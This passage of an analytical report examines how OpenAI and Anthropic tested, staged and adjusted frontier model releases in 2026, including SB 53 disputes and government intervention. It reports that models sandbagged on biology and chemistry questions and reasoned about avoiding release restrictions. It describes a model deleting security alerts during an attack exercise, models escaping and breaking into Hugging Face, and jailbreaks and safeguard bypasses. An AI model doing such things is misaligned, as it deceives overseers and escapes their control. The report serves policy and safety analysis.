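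OpenAI's testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the second model, which judges danger. In one of two exercises, they found six complete universal jailbreaks, tricks that get forbidden help on every request in a set. In the other, they found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. The British institute took about ten hours to develop its own jailbreak, which worked on 78 per cent of a set of forbidden requests with up to 200 attempts at each.

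OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its testers had found were no reason to delay the release and that it would fix the gaps over time. It argued that an attacker would also have to get past the other safeguards, and that someone who tricks the model once may still lose the account. This argument is reasonable for attackers who need many sessions but weaker for those who need only one answer. The testers had used older models, starting with GPT-5.2 Thinking in December and ending with GPT-5.2-Codex in January. OpenAI thought a newer model could change some results, but probably not by much. Testing on older models was a shortcut, but a defensible one, because the exercise was mainly about the monitor and OpenAI used the same type of monitor with each model.

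The outside testers of dangerous abilities, Irregular and Apollo, both used a "near-final" model, which was closer to the one customers got. Apollo completed its tests this time and found that the model was much better at sabotage than its predecessors when told to attempt it, scoring 0.88 out of 1 against 0.75 for GPT-5.2. The model also sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about biology or chemistry, and in some cases it reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI gives no dates for either evaluator's access, so we can't tell from its card whether they had more time than Apollo had with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's outside tests look more rushed partly because Anthropic published the dates.

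OpenAI also staged the release. The Decoder reported that paying ChatGPT users could use GPT-5.3-Codex at launch in the Codex app, in a terminal, in code editors and on the web, and that outside developers would get access later. thezvi confirms in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that the model wasn't available through the API. Inside Codex, OpenAI knows who is logged in and can act against that account, but an API request may come from one of thousands of people using another company's product. OpenAI planned to let those companies attach an identifier to each user's requests, so that OpenAI could restrict one person without cutting off the whole company.

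The staged release cost OpenAI some sales, because companies that build their own tools on its models had to wait. A full delay would have cost more, and the staged release may even have helped Codex, because for a time programmers who wanted the new model had to use OpenAI's own product. A month later, OpenAI extended the "High" safeguards to a general model in ChatGPT and the developer interface, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

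### The safeguard in dispute

The safeguards described so far protect against people who misuse the model. OpenAI's framework also covers harm that models cause on their own, for example by deceiving their developers or disabling the systems that monitor them. Within days of the launch, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California law by launching the model without the safeguards its framework required against this kind of harm.

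Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, five weeks before the launch. According to National Law Review's *Client Alert* (2026), its strictest rules apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and, before releasing a new frontier model, a report on the model's abilities and risk assessments. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

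SB 53 requires each company to write its own framework, follow it, and not make misleading statements about whether it does. The law doesn't set a minimum testing period or list the tests a company must run. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan this was a low floor because a company can adopt any plan it likes and change it when it needs to.

The dispute therefore depends on the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI interprets it to mean that a model rated "High" for hacking needs the extra safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, meaning that it can carry out a long attack without a person directing it. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do this. It acknowledged in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and said they didn't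 look ambiguous to him.

Four passages of the framework bear on the question.

| Part of the framework | What OpenAI wrote | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for "High" hacking ability | Requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project's |
| Risks of "High" hacking ability | A model that can get past OpenAI's controls is a threat "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
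| Response to long-range autonomy | If the model is also "High" in any area, requires a report on misalignment safeguards | The Midas Project's |
| Arguments a safeguards report can use | One is that the model can't act autonomously | Partly each |

The framework contains the phrase that OpenAI relies on, but uses it to describe the risk, not the requirement. OpenAI can answer that the risk and the requirement appear side by side in one table, under a heading that describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", so a safeguard is unnecessary where its risk is absent. This argument is serious, but the framework already requires a report for any model that combines a "High" rating with autonomy. The hacking rule would add very little if it applied only to that combination.

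In the last row, a lack of autonomy is one of the arguments OpenAI can make in a safeguards report, which implies that OpenAI has to write the report and defend the claim there. The best way to reconcile the passages therefore seems to be that "High" hacking ability triggers the requirement by itself, and that OpenAI could have met it by showing that the model wasn't autonomous enough to be dangerous. The text supports the Midas Project's view that the requirement applied, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's reasons would have been enough to meet it.

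OpenAI based its view on the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and on substitute tests such as Terminal-Bench. It admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy. Some of the other results in the card are hard to reconcile with its conclusion. OpenAI wrote that the network scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and CAISI saw the model still making discoveries after tens of hours of work. In one scenario, the model found a key in a log file, used it to delete the security alerts it had set off, and completed the task. The model was following instructions to attack, so this isn't evidence about its intentions, but it is close to the ability to defeat monitoring that the framework warns about.

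OpenAI may well have been right that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the necessary autonomy, even if it misread its own rule. The framework sets a high bar for autonomy, since a model must be able to complete an attack that causes severe harm and trick people along the way if necessary. GPT-5.3-Codex failed the hardest scenario for evading defences and solved none of the challenges in a separate Irregular test of planning multi-stage attacks.

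OpenAI had some protection in place, but by its own account not enough to satisfy such a requirement. It had been monitoring how its staff used Codex for five months, but it reviewed the sessions afterwards, so it could spot bad behaviour but not stop it. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

The disputed rule covers use inside the company, so holding the model back from customers for another month would not have met it if OpenAI's own engineers had kept using the model at scale. To comply, OpenAI would have had to build better controls, restrict its own staff or write down why neither was necessary. Restricting staff could have slowed OpenAI relative to its competitors, because OpenAI said that Codex was greatly speeding up its own development. But there is no evidence that the company left out the safeguards to keep up with Anthropic.

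A simpler explanation is that OpenAI noticed the problem late. It wrote in the card that it had "recently realized" how people might read the rule. A company with no deadline could have revised the framework before launching, as the Midas Project argued OpenAI should have done. Revising the wording would have been easy, so OpenAI had little to gain from leaving it unchanged, except perhaps an earlier launch.

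### What California has done

Only California's attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53, so the Midas Project could not take OpenAI to court. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No lawsuit or fine over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by early December 2026. That doesn't clear OpenAI, because an investigation could be under way in private and no court has ruled on which reading of the framework is right.

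SB 53 was very new when the complaint arrived. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, said that week it was too soon to judge the law's effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). An earlier bill of his, which Newsom vetoed, had included outside audits, but SB 53 does not. An auditor could have asked to see OpenAI's internal evidence on autonomy, whereas the public has only the system card and OpenAI's own statements.

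The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. On the rough estimates given earlier, a month's delay in the third quarter of 2026 would have cost Anthropic between $0.4 billion and $0.77 billion, or $1 million every hour or two. OpenAI's figures would differ, and a court could count several violations, but fines of this size can't do much to slow a launch. Bad publicity and the risk of stricter laws probably matter more to a company deciding whether to wait.

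In July 2026, during an internal test, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston then renewed the complaint, as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* Johnston argued that OpenAI had excused itself in February because its model lacked autonomy, but that these models clearly had it, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish what it learned. The later models were more capable, so the break-in doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous, but it does show that the rule in dispute was about a real danger that could arise before a model went on sale.

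*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover that incident and that Wiener called this a mistake. By then OpenAI also wanted a stronger law, although it had once opposed SB 53, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company's requests included monitoring models for serious incidents during training and evaluation and preventing them from bypassing a lab's internal security. Both proposals deal with what a model does inside the company, as the disputed safeguard did.

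### Admitting haste and breaking a promise

Anthropic and OpenAI were open to different criticisms in February. Anthropic volunteered that its staff had worked under time pressure, and it published the dates that show how little time Apollo had. No one has shown that this haste broke Anthropic's framework, which left the decision on safety levels to its chief executive and a designated safety officer. OpenAI's card doesn't contain a similar admission, and the company had spent months developing its safeguards against hackers. OpenAI was accused of going ahead with its release without keeping a specific promise it had made.

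Anthropic's problem may have been more serious for safety than OpenAI's, because rushed work can leave a fault in any test unnoticed, while OpenAI's missing safeguard mattered only if its model had an ability it probably lacked. Under SB 53, however, OpenAI's problem is more serious, because a lab risks a fine if it fails to carry out a precise commitment but faces no penalty for testing in a hurry if it says so.

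This gives labs a reason to promise less, or to promise it more vaguely. OpenAI planned to rewrite its rule to match its own interpretation, and Anthropic replaced its framework later the same month. California could counter this by insisting on specific commitments. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the state's early choices that will shape how it manages these risks for years.

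## How OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their safety rules with rivals in mind

Labs write their own conditions for releasing a model, so a lab can loosen them without shortening its testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised these conditions with rivals in mind. Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a general promise to pause when it couldn't make a model safe enough, arguing that pausing alone might only help less careful companies.

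### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI listed the clause among the changes when it announced the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The clause applies when another frontier lab has a model that reaches "High" or "Critical" in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement, and has not protected it as well as OpenAI promises to protect its own. Such a model makes the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less of the total harm. OpenAI can then require weaker safeguards in that area, on four conditions:

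1. It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. Its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to prove it.

The second condition is looser than it sounds because the framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A series of hacks that cost companies $10 billion would fall below that threshold.

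The clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards but doesn't excuse it from testing. Fortune reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, which it would have to disclose publicly. Its announcements in the second half of 2026 describe stricter safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August after the Hugging Face break-in, said OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release and had put its largest planned training run on hold. Its new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the new requirements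 slow its releases.

However, OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. A high baseline makes the risk that OpenAI adds look smaller, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce that this influenced a decision. So the public might not learn that a rival's careless release had influenced an ordinary decision about safeguards, although it would probably learn of a formal adjustment under the clause.

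The clause also seems to be unchanged. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new framework was on the way, but OpenAI's August post doesn't mention the clause, and no new framework seems to have appeared by early December. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical". On 7 August 2026, it decided that Astra might have reached that level in hacking, and eleven days later it still described the update as future work. In November, it rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, "Critical" under its framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

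A second document may limit how far OpenAI can use the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its official framework under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the European code. In it, OpenAI says that it won't release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and makes no exception for what rivals do. The document also covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, so both apply. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards in response to a rival, it would still have to argue that the remaining risk was acceptable or break the framework that California requires it to follow. But OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, and it can amend this document too.

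### What Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to make a broader promise. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could provide at once, it would first try a stopgap, such as blocking some answers or substituting a weaker model. If that failed, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete it. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need such strong measures only rarely.

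A footnote to this promise already made an exception for rivals. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another lab passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and this posed a serious risk to the world. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the footnote's history. The original 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic broadened it in the second version, which took effect in October 2024. OpenAI added its own exception six months later.

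Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February. It removes the general commitment and divides the safeguards into those Anthropic will maintain whatever others do and those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It still promises to delay development or release in two situations:

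- Anthropic is clearly ahead, with no competitor close to a similar model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then wait until it at least matches them.

Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress into one. So Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and kept a narrow one that depends on its competitors. Williams and Freund note that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from pausing unilaterally the biggest change.

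| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rule | Enough safeguards before release | Enough safeguards, or a pause | Keep existing safeguards; stronger ones are mostly recommendations for the industry |
| Effect of a careless rival | Can lower safeguards in that area | Can lower required safeguards | Can cite the rival's risk as a reason to go ahead |
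| Must stay stricter than that rival | Yes | No | No |
| Must disclose | The change, and evidence that it is still stricter | The overall risk from AI, including its own | How it compares with rivals, the benefits of going ahead, and its lobbying for regulation |
| Who decides | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board and Trust must both approve |

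(The Trust is an outside body that helps oversee Anthropic.)

Anthropic rewrote its safety rules mainly because of a collective action problem. It argued that the danger depends on what all the labs do, and that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful labs would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do useful safety research. The company concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

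Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the accompanying announcement. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous: its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Slow laboratory studies didn't settle the question, because more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic also said that the US government had little interest in AI safety rules, and that some of the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to build.

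None of these reasons is about coding revenue. Anthropic admits that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", but gives this as a reason to publish the goals, so that staff have to take them seriously.

One change did affect coding models directly. Nineteen days after launching Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher threshold, which that model had nearly reached, and kept only the much higher threshold about compressing AI progress. Little was lost immediately because Anthropic was already doing most of what the lower threshold required. But its next coding models, which were about to cross that threshold, no longer had to stay below it.

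### What Anthropic added

In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover the models on sale and some that only its own staff use. They judge the overall danger and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. If Anthropic considers the risk high in absolute terms, it must say so, even if rivals are worse. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. If a competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay a launch to do so.

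Williams and Freund value the added openness and say no other lab explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and evaluates its own work. It must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out a lot.

The reports also do little to slow a hurried launch, because Anthropic can release a model between reports and discuss any new risks in the system card. A report can help outsiders judge a decision afterwards, whereas the old rule required adequate safeguards before release.

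Anthropic has revised the policy at least four times since. In April 2026 it added that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, which Anthropic (2026) describes in its change log as a clarification. Later that month it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, says the company would "strongly consider pausing" even where no promise requires it. That version also lets a report describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so the report can omit a model launched in those last weeks. None of the four revisions restored the general commitment to pause.

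### A careless rival with a strong coding model

Suppose a rival releases a coding model that can find and exploit serious software flaws by itself, and lets anyone use it with little monitoring. Suppose also that OpenAI and Anthropic each have a similar model nearly ready, but need another month to finish their safeguards against hackers.

Before April 2025, OpenAI's framework included no stated way for the company to lower its requirements in response to a rival. Now OpenAI can test the rival's model, confirm that the model is "High" for hacking and poorly protected, announce an adjustment and launch with weaker safeguards. It might check fewer users' identities, for example, or block fewer security requests. The launch could come sooner, since OpenAI would have less to build and to test against attacks, and honest programmers would run into fewer refusals. OpenAI's safeguards would still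 have to be stronger than the rival's.

The condition about overall risk would be the hardest to meet. Criminals who already have the rival's model would gain little from an equally good one, but they would gain from a better one. To win coding customers, OpenAI would want a better coding model than the rival's, and that model would probably be better at hacking too. A lab that is catching up can therefore justify using the clause more easily than one about to take the lead. OpenAI would also find it hard to use the clause to drop the internal safeguard at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to escape.

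The new policy makes little difference for Anthropic in this case. Version 2.2 had no formal threshold for hacking. Anthropic promised only to keep assessing the danger, to test for it before or after release, and to consider limiting access to models with advanced hacking skills. Version 3.0 drops those promises. Under either version, Anthropic could launch without finishing its hacking safeguards, whatever the rival had done, or it could choose to wait.

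The result changes if the new models can also program well enough to speed up AI research dramatically. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing the model. Without it, the company would have had to hold back or invoke the footnote and lower the requirement. Under version 3.0, it can go ahead without that security. If it justifies this by pointing to the rival, it must publish the comparison and get approval from the Board and the Trust. The rival's launch also cancels both of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay, since Anthropic is no longer clearly ahead and at least one competitor is careless.

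### The argument over pausing alone

Anthropic's defence is strongest for a long pause. If it stopped for a year or more to build protections that may need government help, customers and researchers would probably go elsewhere, and it would have less influence on how other companies behave. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they think it is better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise Anthropic won't follow. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

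The defence is much weaker for a delay of a few weeks. By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic could have afforded to wait a month in the third quarter of 2026. In Gan's model of the race, one lab can also reduce the danger somewhat by slowing down alone. But Gan treats the labs as equally careful, while Anthropic's argument depends on its rivals being less careful.

Both companies have since slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer, and Anthropic later delayed training a powerful model. These delays suggest that Anthropic could have kept a promise to wait for a limited time, say two months, when its safeguards weren't ready, though they don't show that a lab could safely stop for a year. Williams and Freund propose other promises Anthropic could have made alone, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They also argue that a real pause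 would have been a credible warning that might have pushed governments to act, and that a report admitting high risk would not have the same effect.

The main objection to such exceptions is that when one company uses them, others gain a reason to do the same. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards because of a careless rival, Anthropic can cite one more competitor to justify going ahead, and other companies could then cite both. Eleven have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund fear that some will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own without adding anything in return.

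OpenAI's condition that it must stay stricter than the rival limits this process. If every lab had the same condition, the process would stop somewhere above the level of the most careless lab, but that could still be very low. The condition about overall risk helps less than it seems to, because each lab judges only its own step. If five labs in turn each raised the risk by 5 per cent, and each called that too little to matter, the total would rise by about 28 per cent. Anthropic doesn't have to stay stricter than its rivals, but it has promised to keep its current protections against biological and chemical weapons whatever its rivals do. It has made no similar promise about hacking.

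No chain of this kind has started yet, as far as anyone outside the labs can tell, so the objection is about what the rules allow. OpenAI's clause is safer when a lab isn't sure what its rivals are doing. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it lowers any safeguards, so they stay as they are if it can't tell. Anthropic must wait for its competitors' standard only if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful, and it expects that it often won't have enough information to know. In those cases, it has no duty to wait.

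## February to September 2026: Claude Mythos held back, released and adjusted

In spring 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at hacking. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributes this decision to the large increase in the model's abilities. None of Anthropic's own rules required it, including the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had dropped its promises about hacking in February. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that look after important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

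Two months later Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable after three days, and then delayed OpenAI's next model.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives it to selected defenders |
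| 16 April | Anthropic puts Claude Opus 4.7 on general sale |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on early government access to frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls and Anthropic switches off both models |
| 26 June | OpenAI confirms that only vetted customers will get GPT-5.6 at first |
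| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 for everyone |
| 7 August | Anthropic loosens Fable's biology safeguards |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 with looser hacking safeguards |

### How much of a lead the delay cost

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, posted a list on X on 21 October of nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. He said Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but waited until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He wrote of the delay, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

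Amodei was replying to a critic, Nathan Calvin of Encode, five days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, so he had good reason to make the sacrifice sound large. Counting from February also overstates the delay. Anthropic's staff got only an early version that month, after a 24-hour alignment review, and any lab would have needed some weeks more to finish and test the model. A better starting point is 7 April, when the model was good enough to give to partners. Fable 5 went on sale nine weeks later.

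The best outside measure of the lead comes from *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which the research institute Epoch AI published two days after Fable's launch. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Most of the benchmarks test exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

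These figures allow a rough check on Amodei's claim:

1. On 7 April, Mythos Preview was at a level that the trend would have reached in early November.
2. If OpenAI stayed three months ahead of the trend, it would reach that level in early August.
3. A general release on 7 April would therefore have given Anthropic about four months in front. Releasing a model of the same class on 9 June left about two.

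So the delay used up roughly half of the lead, which fits Amodei's "significant chunk". But the intervals are so wide that the true lead could have been anywhere from zero to about a year. A lead in hacking also doesn't necessarily mean an equal lead in the ordinary programming that businesses pay for. Epoch found that an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, so the model Anthropic had in February may not have been far ahead of the one OpenAI released in April.

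### Other reasons to wait

Anthropic was also short of computing power. Soon after the launch of Opus 4.7, Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* reported that customers were facing tighter usage limits and periodic outages. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much to use as the later Fable 5. Even with Fable, Anthropic planned in June to include it in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough capacity. It could therefore hardly have offered Mythos Preview to subscribers in April.

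A shortage of computers limits how much a company can sell, but Anthropic was also limiting who could buy. It kept Mythos Preview for defenders and set aside up to $100 million of free use for them, when it could have offered the model to any business willing to pay the high price, as it did with Fable 5 from the first day. In the month before Fable's launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). That suggests the safeguards were what held up the launch by then.

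OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", meaning that it restricted Mythos to make the model seem more impressive. Epoch's review supports this charge only in part. Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploit development. It was the first model to complete the whole attack in one of the UK government's simulated networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

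It is unclear whether Mythos Preview is better than older models at finding flaws. Twenty-one organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws in May than their 2025 average, but they were spending far more on the search, so an older model might have found many of the same ones. In curl, one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the AI tools they already had.

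Safety therefore seems to be the main reason Anthropic did not sell Mythos Preview to businesses in general. Any wider release would have been small, so the delay cost Anthropic less business than its length suggests. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, even though the company withheld its best model for most of that time. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but only if Anthropic had found the computers to run it.

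Anthropic also kept competing while it held Mythos back. Opus 4.7 went on sale nine days after the Mythos announcement, a week before GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.8 followed before June. Axios reported that Opus 4.7 made major gains on benchmarks but got a mixed reception, with complaints about bugs and token costs, and that OpenAI was courting frustrated developers. So Anthropic waited despite pressure from a rival in the coding market. It could do so partly because the models it was already selling brought in so much money.

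### A quicker launch with blunter safeguards

Anthropic said in April that it hoped to release a Mythos-level model to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company made such a model public less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

Anthropic acknowledged that hurry affected the June launch. It wanted to release Fable "both safely and quickly", so it made the safeguards cruder than it would have liked. Classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Claude's abilities into another model. When one fires, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set them to catch many requests that were probably harmless, and at launch they blocked almost all biology requests. They fired in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average,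 but would have fired constantly for a biologist.

Finishing more precise classifiers before release would have delayed Fable "by weeks or months", according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic saved that time by blocking too much, including legitimate questions from customers. This is much safer than blocking too little, but it later gives the company a commercial reason to loosen the safeguards.

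Anthropic doesn't appear to have cut its testing of these safeguards. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own teams, the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards in the weeks before launch. Participants in a public bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent Fable single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable complied with none of the requests.

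The weakness was again that an outside tester had little time. The UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic calls a "brief initial testing window", and Anthropic launched without waiting to see whether the institute would succeed. Anthropic argued that perfect resistance is probably impossible, so it aimed to make jailbreaks slow and expensive and to catch attackers through monitoring. To do this, it required businesses to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days, which many disliked.

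No source reports that OpenAI's progress set the June date, but there was competitive pressure. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a restricted OpenAI model, was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. Epoch thought some such comparisons had understated Mythos, because they used the early checkpoint or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. But in May, customers and executives had only the earlier comparisons to judge by.

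### Washington sets the dates

At 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). The company had no quick way to check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of American export controls in this way.

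Amazon researchers had found a way past one of Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. By Anthropic's account, the bypass therefore gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the comparison is specific enough for others to check.

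Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so the fix made Fable worse for Anthropic's most commercially important customers. The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

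Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Outsiders also found it hard to tell whether the administration was worried about safety or wanted to hurt Anthropic, because the two were already on bad terms.

The government had meanwhile started to build a procedure for checking models before release. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, requires the national security agencies to create a classified test of hacking ability. They must also design a framework under which developers can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies as a frontier model and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Lawfare writes that the White House cancelled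 a signing ceremony for that draft hours before it was due, reportedly after calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

The framework is formally voluntary. Just Security notes that the order explicitly creates no licence requirement, and that the president could not lawfully have imposed one without authority from an existing or new law. But OpenAI soon found it difficult to refuse. It had not planned to restrict GPT-5.6 but stopped the rollout when the White House asked, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, which cites Politico. Altman told staff on 25 June that the government would approve access customer by customer. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*, citing The Guardian, adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick personally pressed Altman to get other agencies' agreement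 even for this limited release.

OpenAI complied with the request but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", RANE (2026) reported. It launched GPT-5.6 for everyone on 9 July, 13 days after confirming the preview. This is one of the best-documented changes to a release plan in the period, and the government, rather than a competitor, caused it.

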